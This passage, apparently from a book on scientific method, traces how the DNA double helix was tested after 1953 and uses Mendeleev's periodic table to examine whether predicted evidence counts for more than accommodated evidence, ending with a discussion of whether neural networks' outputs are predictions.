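The proposed copying mechanism, now called semi-conservative, predicted that the atoms of an old molecule would be divided between two new molecules, each with one old strand and one new one. Biologists also considered two other mechanisms. In conservative copying, the old molecule stays whole and an entirely new one forms. In dispersive copying, the old molecule breaks up, and every strand of the new molecules contains both old and new pieces.

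Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, found a way to tell old DNA from new by weight. They grew bacteria for 14 generations on food whose nitrogen was nearly all the heavy isotope nitrogen-15, which made the bacteria's DNA heavy. Then they added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen-14, so that all DNA made from then on would be light, and took samples as the bacteria multiplied.

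To separate heavy DNA from light, they spun each sample in a solution of caesium chloride for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions a minute. The spinning makes the solution denser towards the outside, and DNA collects in a band where the solution matches its own density, about 1.71 grams per cubic centimetre. Heavy and light DNA differ by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, but this is enough to produce two distinct bands. The three schemes predict different bands:

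| Scheme | At the switch | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | All heavy | All halfway | Half halfway, half light |
| Conservative | All heavy | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive | All heavy | All halfway | All three quarters of the way to light |

After one generation, the DNA formed a single band between the heavy and light positions, which ruled out conservative copying. After two generations, there were equal amounts of halfway and light DNA, which ruled out the dispersive scheme. Meselson and Stahl measured the middle band at 50% of the way between the other two, give or take 2%. Samples from later generations still contained only halfway and light DNA.

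This prediction depends on each strand in the model containing all the information needed to make the other. But the structure alone does not imply that cells use this information to copy DNA. Watson and Crick also had to assume that the strands separate and that each stays whole while a new partner forms on it. If the bacteria had shown conservative copying, biologists could have dropped this assumption and kept the double helix.

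Meselson and Stahl concluded that each DNA molecule had two halves that stayed intact during copying. They acknowledged that they had not shown that the halves were single strands, or even that their molecules had the structure Watson and Crick proposed.

### Heating and cooling

They then heated the halfway DNA to 100°C for 30 minutes. It split into equal amounts of two kinds of molecule, each with about half the original molecular weight. Their densities differed by 0.015 grams per cubic centimetre, almost exactly the difference between heavy and light DNA. A mixture of heated heavy DNA and heated light DNA gave nearly the same result. So one half of the molecule was entirely old and the other entirely new, and each was a single continuous piece.

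DNA from salmon sperm, by contrast, collapsed when heated but kept the same molecular weight. Meselson and Stahl thought that either the salmon strands were more tightly bound or the bacterial molecule was more complex than the double helix. The second possibility would have been evidence against Watson and Crick's model. By the late 1970s, other work had firmly established that the two strands do in general separate.

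In 1960 Julius Marmur, Paul Doty and their colleagues at Harvard reported that the separated strands of heated bacterial DNA pair up again if they cool slowly but mostly stay apart if they cool quickly. The model explains why the strands can separate and rejoin. The hydrogen bonds between the bases are much weaker than the bonds along each backbone, so moderate heat separates the strands without breaking them, and a long strand fits only a partner with the matching sequence. The model does not give the temperature at which the strands separate, so researchers had to measure it. That temperature depends on the salt in the solution and on the proportion of G–C pairs, which hold more firmly.

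### The direction of the strands

Crick had used the symmetry of the A form to infer that the strands run in opposite directions. Josse, Kaiser and Kornberg tested this without X-rays in *Enzymatic Synthesis of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1961) by measuring how often each base follows each other base along a strand.

Where one strand has A followed by G, its partner has T opposite the A and C opposite the G. The partner therefore reads TC if it runs in the same direction and CT if it runs in the opposite direction. Over a whole sample of DNA, the sequence AG should be as common as TC if the strands run in the same direction, and as common as CT if they run in opposite directions.

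The experiment used DNA polymerase, an enzyme that Arthur Kornberg's group had isolated and that makes new DNA on an existing template. Each base that the enzyme adds arrives with its own phosphate. The team supplied all four bases but made the phosphate radioactive on only one of them, say G. They then broke up the new DNA with enzymes that cut on the far side of each phosphate, which left it attached to the preceding base. The radioactivity on A therefore showed how often A came just before G. Four runs, each with a different base labelled, gave the frequencies of all 16 pairs. Some of the figures for the bacterium *Mycobacterium phlei* are:

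| Neighbouring bases | Frequency | Should match, if strands run opposite ways | Should match, if strands run the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 0.045 | CT, 0.045 | TC, 0.061 |
| GA | 0.066 | TC, 0.061 | CT, 0.045 |
| TA | 0.012 | TA itself, so no test | AT, 0.031 |

The figures fit well with strands that run in opposite directions. They rule out strands that run in the same direction, which would require the sequence AT to be as common as TA.

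This test needed both the pairing rule and the direction of the strands. Josse and colleagues also had to add the chemistry of the polymerase, which nobody could have worked out from the double helix. Their counts came from DNA made in a test tube, so, as Swartz, Trautner and Kornberg noted in a 1962 paper in the same series, the conclusion applied to the natural DNA that the enzyme had copied only by inference.

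### Adding and deleting bases

Watson and Crick had suggested in May 1953 that the order of the bases is a code. By 1961 most biologists thought that this order determined the order of the amino acids, the units that make up a protein, but nobody knew how a cell reads the code. In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, Crick, Barnett, Brenner and Watts-Tobin (1961) proposed that cells read the bases in groups of three from a fixed starting point, with nothing marking the boundaries between groups.

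The sentence THE OLD MAN HID HIS KEY, read three letters at a time, shows what this implies. Adding an X after the first word gives THE XOL DMA NHI DHI SKE Y, which is nonsense after THE. Deleting the M as well gives THE XOL DAN HID HIS KEY, which damages only two words. Adding three letters near one another also leaves the end of the sentence readable, as in THE XOL DXM AXN HID HIS KEY.

The team worked with a virus called T4 that infects bacteria. They could tell whether a particular gene in the virus worked, because the virus could grow in one strain of bacteria only if it did. They started from a mutant made with the dye proflavin, which they had reasons to think adds or deletes bases. Dyes of this family almost always destroyed the gene's function completely. Only 6 of 126 mutants made with a related dye kept some function, compared with about half of those made with chemicals that swap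 one base for another. The team labelled the first mutant "plus", as if it had an extra base. They labelled second mutations that restored the gene's function "minus", mutations that restored it in the minus mutants "plus", and so on, until they had about 80 mutations.

They then tested new combinations of mutations. Two of the same sign should not produce a working gene, and none of the 14 pairs did. A plus and a minus should often work, but not if the shifted stretch between them contains a group that the cell cannot use. From the positions of the mutations they already had, the team worked out where such groups must lie. They predicted that 19 of 28 new combinations would work and 9 would not, and all 28 predictions were correct. Finally, they combined three mutations of the same sign in six cases. Any one or two of the three destroyed the gene's function, but all six triples worked. The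 number of bases in a group was therefore three or a multiple of three.

The result was impressive, but the double helix had a small part in it. The reasoning requires only a row of bases whose order can vary, so a single strand would have done as well. Crick, Barnett and colleagues had to add the fixed starting point, the groups of equal size, the action of the dyes and the unusable groups. They also had to assume that the gene makes a protein, for which they had no direct evidence, and that the protein can tolerate changes in the region they studied.

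### Copying DNA in a test tube

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which Kary Mullis invented in 1983, uses base pairing to copy one stretch of DNA from a sample. A technician adds two short single strands called primers, each about 20 bases long, that match the two ends of the stretch. Heating separates the sample's strands. Cooling lets the primers pair with their matching sites, and a polymerase then extends each primer along the strand it sits on. The strands run in opposite directions, so the two primers can point towards each other, and each new strand then includes the site for the other primer. Every cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, and 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

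The pairing rule also explains why PCR can pick out one stretch of DNA. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of 20 bases, and the human genome has only about 3 billion pairs, so a 20-base primer is unlikely to match the wrong place by chance. PCR also needs two things the model doesn't provide: a way to make primers to order and a polymerase that survives repeated heating, which researchers took from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. In Woodward's terms, PCR is a strong sign of an explanatory relationship, because changing the sequence of the primers changes which piece of DNA gets copied, as the pairing rule predicts.

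### How the strands untwist

The copying scheme required the two strands to separate, but they were wound around each other. Watson and Crick raised this obvious difficulty themselves. They calculated that DNA has about 150 turns per million units of molecular weight and admitted that it was hard to see how the strands could unwind "without everything getting tangled". They did not think the problem would be impossible to overcome, but they had no mechanism for the unwinding.

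The chromosome of *E. coli*, the bacterium Meselson and Stahl used, has about 4.6 million base pairs and so about 440,000 turns to unwind each time it is copied. Their bacteria doubled in number every 50 minutes. The chromosome is also a closed circle, so it has no free ends to spin. A circle's linking number is the number of times its two strands wind around each other. It stays the same however the circle bends or stretches, and *Diversity and Functions of Type II Topoisomerases* notes that it can change only if something cuts a strand, passes DNA through the gap and rejoins the ends.

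Cells have enzymes that do this, which biologists now call topoisomerases. James Wang reported the first in 1971. Some cut one strand and others cut both. According to *Closing the DNA replication cycle*, the linking number is the smallest number of times one strand must pass through the other before the two can separate completely. Other enzymes, called helicases, pull the strands apart.

Nobody could have derived the enzymes that untwist DNA from the 1953 structure. If the structure was right, cells had to have some way to untwist DNA, but only a search could show whether they did. Supporters of the structure were in the same position as Le Verrier when he proposed an unseen planet to preserve Newton's law.

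### The side-by-side model

Before the enzymes were widely known, the untwisting problem led some scientists to doubt that DNA was a double helix. In 1976 G. A. Rodley and colleagues in New Zealand proposed that the two strands lie side by side. In their structure, five base pairs twist to the right, the next five to the left, and so on. The twists nearly cancel, so the strands wind around each other only about once every 100 pairs instead of once every ten. A group led by the crystallographer V. Sasisekharan proposed a similar structure at about the same time.

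Rodley and colleagues calculated that their structure fitted the X-ray photographs of the B form at least as well as the double helix did. It also kept the A–T and G–C pairs, and its strands still ran in opposite directions. It would therefore have passed every test described so far, including Meselson and Stahl's, so a quarter of a century of successful predictions had not shown that DNA was a double helix. Their structure would also have made the untwisting problem about ten times smaller.

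Crick, Wang and Bauer (1979), in *Is DNA Really a Double Helix?*, took the proposal seriously. They thought it inelegant, since nothing explained why the twist should reverse at every fifth pair. But they set such objections aside, remarking that "in science ten weak arguments do not add up to one strong one". They also refused to rely on the photographs of the B form, which had always been rather poor. They turned instead to the linking number. For a circle of about 5,000 pairs, such as the DNA of the monkey virus SV40, the candidates give very different values:

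| Structure | Linking number |
|---|---|
| Double helix | About 500 |
| Rodley's side-by-side structure | About 50 |
| Strands exactly side by side | 0 |

If the linking number were zero, heating the circle would release two separate rings. Experiments in the 1960s had shown that the two strands stay together, which ruled out zero but not 50.

To count links, researchers used electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls molecules through a gel and compact molecules travel faster. Circular DNA from a virus usually has fewer links than it would when relaxed, and the strain makes it coil on itself like a twisted telephone cord. In a gel, such DNA forms separate bands, so the bands must differ in something that comes in whole numbers. When the researchers took DNA from a single band, heated it to just below the temperature at which its strands separate and cooled it again, it returned to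 the same band. When an enzyme cut and rejoined the strands, the DNA spread over several bands. Only the linking number behaves like this, and Crick, Wang and Bauer concluded that neighbouring bands differ by one link.

This made it possible to measure the twist in a piece of DNA. In 1975 Leroy Liu and Wang had used PM2, a viral DNA circle of about 10,000 base pairs. They prepared circles with about 200 fewer links than a relaxed circle and added short single strands of the same DNA. These paired with parts of the circle and forced its own two strands to run side by side there, with no twist. The coiling disappeared once the short strands covered about 20% of the circle.

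The double helix predicts this. A relaxed circle would have about 1,000 links, so the prepared circles, which were missing 200, had 800. With 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs untwisted, the other 8,000 held those 800 links, the usual one link for every ten pairs. Untwisting 2,000 pairs of Rodley's structure would have removed about 20 turns, far too few to account for the 200 missing links. Wang later compared the bands of circles whose lengths differed by a few pairs and refined the figure to 10.4 ± 0.1 pairs per turn.

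The mathematicians William Pohl and G. W. Roberts, who rejected the double helix, argued that the left-handed and right-handed stretches might survive heating. They also suggested that each molecule of a dye used to measure coiling untwists DNA by 5.2 degrees, not 26, and that the enzymes do not cut and rejoin DNA. Crick, Wang and Bauer found the first two suggestions implausible. The double helix accounted for the linking numbers without such special assumptions, although nobody had used those numbers to build the model.

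### What the crystals showed

The molecules in a fibre line up along its length but are rotated at random around it, so a fibre photograph shows only an average. In a good crystal the molecules all have one orientation, and crystallographers can work out the structure without guessing a model first. By the late 1970s chemists could make short pieces of DNA with a chosen sequence and grow crystals from them.

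One of the first results was, surprisingly, a helix that twists to the left. Alexander Rich's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported it in December 1979 in *Molecular structure of a left-handed double helical DNA fragment at atomic resolution*. The helix, formed by a fragment with the sequence CGCGCG, has 12 base pairs per turn. Earlier that year, Crick, Wang and Bauer had warned that the evidence for a right-handed helix was "not yet completely compelling". The left-handed helix still had the base pairs of the 1953 model and strands running in opposite directions.

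*Structure of a B-DNA Dodecamer* describes a piece of 12 base pairs with a more varied sequence, which formed a little more than one full turn of a right-handed helix. Klug regards this as the formal crystallographic proof of the double helix. The middle of the molecule has 9.8 pairs per turn, close to the ten in the original model, but the axis bends by 19 degrees where the ends interlock with neighbouring molecules.

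The fibre data eventually favoured the double helix over the side-by-side structure too, but only 15 years after the topological experiments had settled the question. *Structure factor calculations for a side-by-side model of B-DNA* (1994) compared a side-by-side model with the double helix using the R factor, which measures the mismatch between calculated and observed spots. The R factor was 34% for the double helix and 43% for the side-by-side model.

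Some parts of the 1953 model hold under more conditions than others. The base-pairing rule and the opposite directions of the two strands hold in the A form, the B form and the left-handed form. The direction of the twist depends on the sequence and the conditions, and the number of base pairs per turn varies even among right-handed helices. PCR and semi-conservative copying depend on the parts that hold in all three forms.

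### Questions outside the model

Watson and Crick ended their second paper with a list of questions they could not answer, including what makes the chains unwind and what part proteins play. Kornberg and others spent decades studying the copying process, which turned out to involve dozens of protein complexes. DNA polymerase can build a strand in only one direction, so cells copy one of the two old strands in short pieces and then join the pieces.

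The pairing rule does not show which groups of three bases stand for which amino acids, so biologists had to work out that code by experiment. Even with the code, the sequence of a gene gives only the order of the amino acids in a protein. How the protein folds depends on the forces between those amino acids and the water around them, and the double helix implies nothing about those forces.

The structure also does not explain why a liver cell and a nerve cell with the same DNA make different proteins. Cells switch genes on and off with proteins called transcription factors, which bind to control regions near the genes. Other genes carry the instructions for those factors, and in animals and plants the DNA is also wound around proteins that can block access to it. Predicting how disabling one gene will affect a cell therefore requires knowing a whole network of interactions, which some researchers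 now try to learn from data.

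## The periodic table, and whether predicted evidence counts for more

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev found a repeating pattern in the properties of the chemical elements and used it to describe elements that nobody had yet discovered. Three of the descriptions turned out to be very accurate. Mendeleev could not say what the elements are made of or how their parts fit together, as Watson and Crick could for DNA, and physicists did not work out what causes the pattern until the 20th century. Philosophers often use the case to debate whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to match it. The same question now arises for neural networks, whose outputs engineers routinely call predictions.

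### The gaps in the table

Chemists in the 1860s knew a little over 60 elements. They had tried to measure each one's atomic weight, which is how heavy its atoms are on a scale where hydrogen is about 1, along with its density, its melting point and the compounds it forms. Mendeleev listed the elements by weight and saw that similar behaviour came round again at intervals. With the weights of the time, the 14 elements after hydrogen form two rows:

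| Typical oxide | R₂O | RO | R₂O₃ | RO₂ | R₂O₅ | RO₃ | R₂O₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | Lithium 7 | Beryllium 9.4 | Boron 11 | Carbon 12 | Nitrogen 14 | Oxygen 16 | Fluorine 19 |
| Second row | Sodium 23 | Magnesium 24 | Aluminium 27.4 | Silicon 28 | Phosphorus 31 | Sulphur 32 | Chlorine 35.5 |

The top line gives the formula of the compound that elements in each column typically form with oxygen, where R stands for the element. Pulkkinen argues in *The Value of Completeness* that such a row of oxides guided Mendeleev's predictions.

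The gaps appear further down the list. Zinc has a weight of 65, and the next element known at the time was arsenic, at 75. If arsenic came directly after zinc, it would fall in the column with aluminium, but it behaves like phosphorus, two columns to the right. Mendeleev put it with phosphorus and left two empty places, for elements resembling aluminium and silicon. He left a third between calcium and titanium for an element resembling boron. He called the missing elements eka-aluminium, eka-silicon and eka-boron.

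To estimate an element's properties, Mendeleev's textbook recommended averaging those of its four neighbours in the table. Selenium's neighbours are sulphur (32), arsenic (75), bromine (80) and tellurium (127.5), whose atomic weights average 78.6, close to selenium's 79. Mendeleev did not always keep to this method. In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, the philosophers of science Scerri and Worrall (2001) point out that the method gives 70.9 for eka-aluminium, but Mendeleev published "about 69" without explaining the change. *How Mendeleev issued his predictions* nevertheless finds compelling evidence that he relied on near neighbours in the table.

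His early figures compare with modern values as follows. Atomic volume is atomic weight divided by density.

| Element, with its year of discovery | Atomic weight, predicted in 1869 | Atomic weight, measured | Atomic volume, predicted in 1870 | Atomic volume, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (eka-aluminium), 1875 | 68 | 69.7 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Scandium (eka-boron), 1879 | 45 | 45.0 | 15 | 15.0 |
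| Germanium (eka-silicon), 1886 | 70, later 72 | 72.6 | 13 | 13.6 |

Mendeleev also corrected the atomic weights of known elements. Most chemists gave beryllium a weight of about 14, because they thought its oxide had the formula R₂O₃, like aluminium's. That weight would have put beryllium beside nitrogen, where it did not belong. Mendeleev assumed the formula RO, which lowered the weight to about 9 and put beryllium in the empty place between lithium and boron. Chemists later confirmed the lower weight using gaseous beryllium chloride, without relying on the table.

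### The predictions that failed

Mendeleev got some properties wrong even for the three famous elements. He expected gallium's melting point to lie between those of indium (157°C) and aluminium (660°C), but gallium melts at 30°C. He expected germanium to be very hard to melt, but it melts at about 940°C. He also wrongly thought that hydrogen sulphide would precipitate scandium from solution.

Mendeleev predicted many other elements. The historian William Brock lists nine "later" predictions, of which five succeeded (technetium, rhenium, polonium, francium and protactinium) and four failed. Adding the famous three makes eight successes and four failures. Scerri and Worrall decline to give their own total, because it depends on what counts as a separate prediction, but they think that perhaps a majority failed. In 1904, for example, Mendeleev suggested that there might be six unknown elements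 between hydrogen and lithium, but none exist.

One of Brock's four failures was newtonium, Mendeleev's name for an element that supposedly made up the ether, the medium that physicists had thought carried light. He estimated its weight from the ratios between the weights of successive gases in one group. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. Continuing the trend, he estimated that helium was 23.6 times as heavy as newtonium, which gave newtonium a weight of 0.17. He worked as carefully as he had on gallium, which had known elements on every side. But newtonium lay beyond the edge of the table, where no known elements could show whether the trend continued.

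### Why the table worked

Mendeleev regarded his periodic law as a law of nature, but he never said what makes the properties repeat. His table was therefore a loose predictive fit. He drew about 65 versions of it, and Scerri and Worrall argue that nobody at the time could have stated the law precisely. Yet the table led to correct predictions about elements he had not used to build it.

In 1913 and 1914 the physicist Henry Moseley used X-rays to show that the elements should be ordered by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. Quantum theory later explained why their chemical properties repeat. An atom's electrons fill a series of shells, and elements in the same column generally have the same number of electrons in the outermost shell, which largely determines how they react. Atomic weight usually rises with atomic number, so ordering the elements by weight, as Mendeleev did,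 gives the right order with a few exceptions. For example, tellurium is slightly heavier than iodine but belongs before it because it has one fewer proton. Mendeleev had assumed that chemists had weighed one of them wrongly.

We can separate the effects of atomic weight from those of atomic number by intervention. Nitrogen-15, the isotope Meselson and Stahl used, is about 7% heavier than ordinary nitrogen and has almost the same chemistry. Adding a proton to a nitrogen atom, however, would turn it into oxygen. So atomic weight resembles the barometer's needle, because it is a good guide to an element's chemistry but not the cause of it.

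Chemists can also use atomic number to settle questions that the table left open. In 1881 the French chemist Adolphe Wurtz complained that cobalt and nickel have almost the same atomic weight, so if cobalt had been unknown, the table would have given chemists no reason to look for it. Iron has 26 protons and nickel has 28, so a chemist with Moseley's numbers would know that exactly one element was missing between them. They would not look for newtonium, because no element can have fewer protons than hydrogen, which has one.

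### Prediction and accommodation

In 2003 the philosopher Roger White defined accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates data if it entails them, they are true, and someone built the theory specifically to entail them. It predicts the data if it entails them, they are true, and nobody built it for that purpose. It does not matter whether the data were known before the theory. Astronomers knew about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds for decades before 1915, but general relativity still predicted them in this sense if, as philosophers usually hold, Einstein did not build the theory to match them.

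Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. William Whewell defended it in the 19th century, while John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought predictions seem to count for more because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other good reasons for it.

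In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) uses Mendeleev's periodic table to argue for predictivism. The 1871 table contained 62 elements, and on Maher's account scientists doubted the existence of the three missing elements Mendeleev predicted. After gallium and scandium were discovered, they expected to find the third, and in 1882 the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal. The table then covered 64 elements, and two more are far too few to explain the change. Maher concludes that scientists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted the last two.

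He uses an example about coins to explain why they might have been right. One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads the results back and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads for the hundredth, and the first 99 predictions prove correct. Both now have the same theory about the 100 tosses, and it fits the same 99 results. Yet most people would think the chance of heads on the hundredth toss is about even in the first case and that heads is almost certain in the second.

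Maher's reason is that correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose we initially think there is one chance in a trillion that a person can foresee coin tosses. Someone guessing has a probability of 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, of getting 99 tosses right. After 99 correct predictions, foresight is therefore more likely than luck by about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Anyone can read back a list of past tosses, so doing that doesn't change our opinion. Mendeleev's predictions would similarly show that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method, which chemists had doubted. When John Newlands presented an earlier arrangement to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order.

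The argument works for the coins, but only because we cannot see any method behind the calls. The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, it then hardly matters whether the person predicted the tosses or read them back, because the results already suggest what comes next. The known elements were more like the alternating tosses, since anyone could look at the table and see the columns. Mendeleev also got many predictions wrong, unlike Maher's caller. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's account, when analysed, gives no scientifically significant role to whether the theory or the evidence came first.

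### Scerri and Worrall's reply

Scerri and Worrall dispute the history. The Royal Society gave the Davy Medal jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but had not predicted any new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among the elements chemists already knew, including the way their melting points and atomic volumes rise and fall, but does not mention gallium or scandium.

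Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium with a spectroscope, without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. He could just as easily have found it in 1868, before the table appeared. Scerri and Worrall think it would be "frankly bizarre" to say that gallium would have supported the table much less in that case.

The historian Stephen Brush surveyed 244 chemistry textbooks published between 1871 and 1890 in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Only 76 mention the periodic law, and 43 of those mention the successful predictions. Brush concluded that a predicted element counted for more than one that chemists already knew, though not 31 times as much. Scerri and Worrall reply that if the predictions had been the main evidence, the other 33 books would hardly have left them out. This is not a strong argument, because some of those books may have come out before any prediction had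 succeeded. Also, over half of the 76 books mention the predictions, even though these concerned only three of more than 60 elements. Of the 32 books that mentioned the law in the last five years of the survey, 24 mentioned the predictions, though a mention does not show how much weight an author gave them.

Argon is better evidence. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced the discovery of this unreactive gas in 1895. Its molecular weight was about 40. They used the speed of sound in the gas to calculate the ratio of its specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume. The ratio was 1.66, the value theory gives for a gas whose molecules are single atoms. So argon's atomic weight was also about 40, and Mendeleev's table had no space for such an element.

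Chemists considered several solutions. Rayleigh and Ramsay suggested that argon might be a mixture, 93.3% of an element with a weight of 37 and 6.7% of one with a weight of 82. They chose these proportions to give an average of 40. Mendeleev preferred to think that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. There was no independent evidence for either idea, and neither was widely accepted.

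The solution was to add a new column to the table, between the column of fluorine and chlorine and that of lithium and sodium. Chemists could check this move, although it looks equally contrived. Helium, krypton and xenon also had to fit into the column, each in a different row, without disturbing the pattern among the other elements, and they did. The column also had a vacancy for a gas with an atomic weight of about 20, and in 1898 Ramsay and Morris Travers discovered neon. Mendeleev called the result a "glorious confirmation" of the periodic law. The fit was not perfect, because argon is slightly heavier than potassium, which comes after it, and chemists could not explain that until they understood atomic number.

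Scerri and Worrall therefore distinguish two things that people call accommodation. Sometimes scientists know a fact before they have the theory but do not use it to settle any of the theory's details. Scerri and Worrall argue that such a fact supports the theory as much as a new discovery would. At other times scientists choose a detail of a theory to match a fact, as Ptolemy chose the speeds of the epicycles to match the planets' backward motion. That fact gives no extra reason to believe the general theory. In Copernicus's system, by contrast, planets must appear to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes them.

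White counts a fact as predicted by a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if the fact was already known. So Scerri and Worrall refute the idea that new evidence counts for more because it is new, but they agree with White that how a theory was built matters. It is still disputed why this should matter if the theory and the evidence are the same either way.

### Forced fits and overfitting

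Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, begins by rejecting the popular view that only predictions test a theory. The view draws on an analogy with an archer, who deserves more credit for hitting a bull's-eye than for shooting at a barn and then painting a bull's-eye around the arrow. Lipton replies that this confuses the theory with the theorist. Different data would have refuted the theory whether or not its author had seen them first. Seeing the data first protected only the author, who could have written a different theory if the data had been different.

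Lipton's own answer is that scientists who know the data may fudge a theory to fit, perhaps without realising it. They want the theory to be simple and also to cover varied evidence, but these aims conflict, so they may sacrifice simplicity to reach the known result. Scientists who don't yet know the result have no reason to complicate the theory and wouldn't know what to add. Doctors in a double-blind drug trial likewise judge more reliably because they don't know which patients received the drug.

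An example is Mendeleev's attempt in 1879 to explain why gallium melts at such a low temperature. He argued that the lightest element has the highest melting point in one group, and the heaviest does in others. Gallium's group lies between them, so its middle member, gallium, should melt most easily. He had never used such an argument to predict anything, and it went against his usual method of averaging neighbours. The fit is plainly forced, but that creates a difficulty for Lipton, because if we can see the fudge in the theory, we can mark the theory down for it and ignore how the theory arose. Knowing that a theory predicted its evidence helps only when we can't fully judge the theory ourselves. That is often the case, since theories can be complicated and their authors are not impartial.

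Prediction also carries a risk, because someone who knows what a theory predicts may adjust the measurements instead of the theory. This cannot happen if the measurements came first. De Boisbaudran at first insisted that gallium's properties differed from Mendeleev's description, but later changed his mind. Scerri and Worrall think it extremely unlikely that he fudged his results, because he was so determined to show that he owed Mendeleev nothing.

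Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make the worry about forced fits more precise by connecting it with overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists do nothing to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds one from all of it. If we can see both theories and calculate their Akaike scores, which subtract a penalty for each adjustable parameter, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. But if we don't know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

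This is the most precise of the arguments, and it explains why machine learning researchers hold data back. It applies less well to Mendeleev, because his table was not a formula with a definite number of adjustable parameters and so could not have been given an Akaike score. The discovery of gallium was good evidence that the columns were not an accident of the 62 elements Mendeleev knew. But ruling out overfitting could not have shown whether the pattern continued beyond the edge of the table.

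### A network that detects tumours

Machine learning researchers call any model output a prediction, even if the model saw the same input during training. The physicist Michele Pizzochero and the philosopher Emanuele Ratti argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) that most correct outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction in White's sense.

Researchers trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They used small images cropped from microscope slides at one Dutch hospital, which pathologists had labelled as showing cancer or not. They then tested the network on two slides held back from that hospital and on 34,904 images from another hospital that prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with cancer a higher score than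 a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Over five training runs, the AUC averaged 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

Pizzochero and Ratti class the network's correct answers on these test images as at least partly accommodation, even though it had not seen any of the images, because training selects a network for the patterns it can use and not for individual images. A held-out image from the first hospital has the same patterns of cancer and of that hospital's stain as the training images, so they class a correct answer on it as pure accommodation. An image from the second hospital shares the patterns of cancer but has a different stain, so they class a correct answer on it as a mixture of accommodation and prediction. A pure prediction would require an image with nothing in common with the training data, which the network could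 classify correctly only by luck.

To place an answer between these extremes, they use the 512 numbers that the network computes from each image just before its final step. These numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1, define a point z(x) for the image x. They then find the k training images whose points are nearest, call them x₁ to xₖ, and average the distances:

S = [ |z(x) − z(x₁)| + … + |z(x) − z(xₖ)| ] / (k√2)

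They call S the prediction score. None of the 512 numbers is negative, so two points can be at most √2 apart, which happens when their directions are at right angles. Dividing by √2 keeps S between 0 (pure accommodation) and 1 (pure prediction).

With k = 10, the correct answers at the second hospital had a median score of 0.11. For a single neighbour, that distance corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees out of a possible 90. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21, and the highest score was 0.36. Incorrect answers had a median of 0.19. Among correct answers, the network was less confident when the score was higher (rank correlation −0.85 at k = 100). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that networks are worst at the kind of success that predictivists value most.

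But the score may not measure what they want it to. The network computes its answer directly from the 512 numbers, so an image that it classifies correctly and confidently will tend to lie near training images of the same class, however unusual the original image looked. If a network had learned to recognise cancer under any stain, it would place a strangely coloured slide among the familiar ones. The slide would then get a low score, and they would count successful generalisation as accommodation. At k = 1,000, the median score for correct answers was 0.18 on held-out images from the first hospital and 0.19 at the second, although only the first group is supposed to be pure accommodation. They take the similarity as further support for their view, but it could equally mean that the score is barely sensitive to the change of hospital.

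Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the exercise with ESM-2, a much larger model from Meta with 650 million parameters. It was trained to fill in hidden amino acids in tens of millions of protein sequences. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. The model filled in 5,583 of these correctly. Because the full training set was too big to use, they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 sequences from the same source. The median score was 0.17 at k = 10 and 0.22 at k = 1,000, and using the full set could only have lowered these figures.

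This makes it plausible that the new proteins resembled old ones, as most new database entries do. But the check is coarser than the one on tumours, because each protein has a single score, which doesn't separate easy gaps from hard ones within the same protein. The check also needs a baseline, because a score of 0.17 would not show much if scrambled sequences or unrelated proteins also scored about 0.2.

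### Whether Einstein only accommodated

The argument seems to apply to too many predictions. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight, and observers confirmed this in 1919. But the bending depends on features of gravity that were already present in the data Einstein had. If sharing a pattern with known data is enough to make a prediction partly accommodation, then this one was, and perhaps every other successful prediction in science was too.

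Pizzochero and Ratti reply that data can constrain the choice of a theory, and so can principles that do not come from those data. Einstein relied on principles specific to physics, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The consequences of such principles are still predictions. A neural network has only general-purpose constraints, so its answers depend almost entirely on patterns in its training data.

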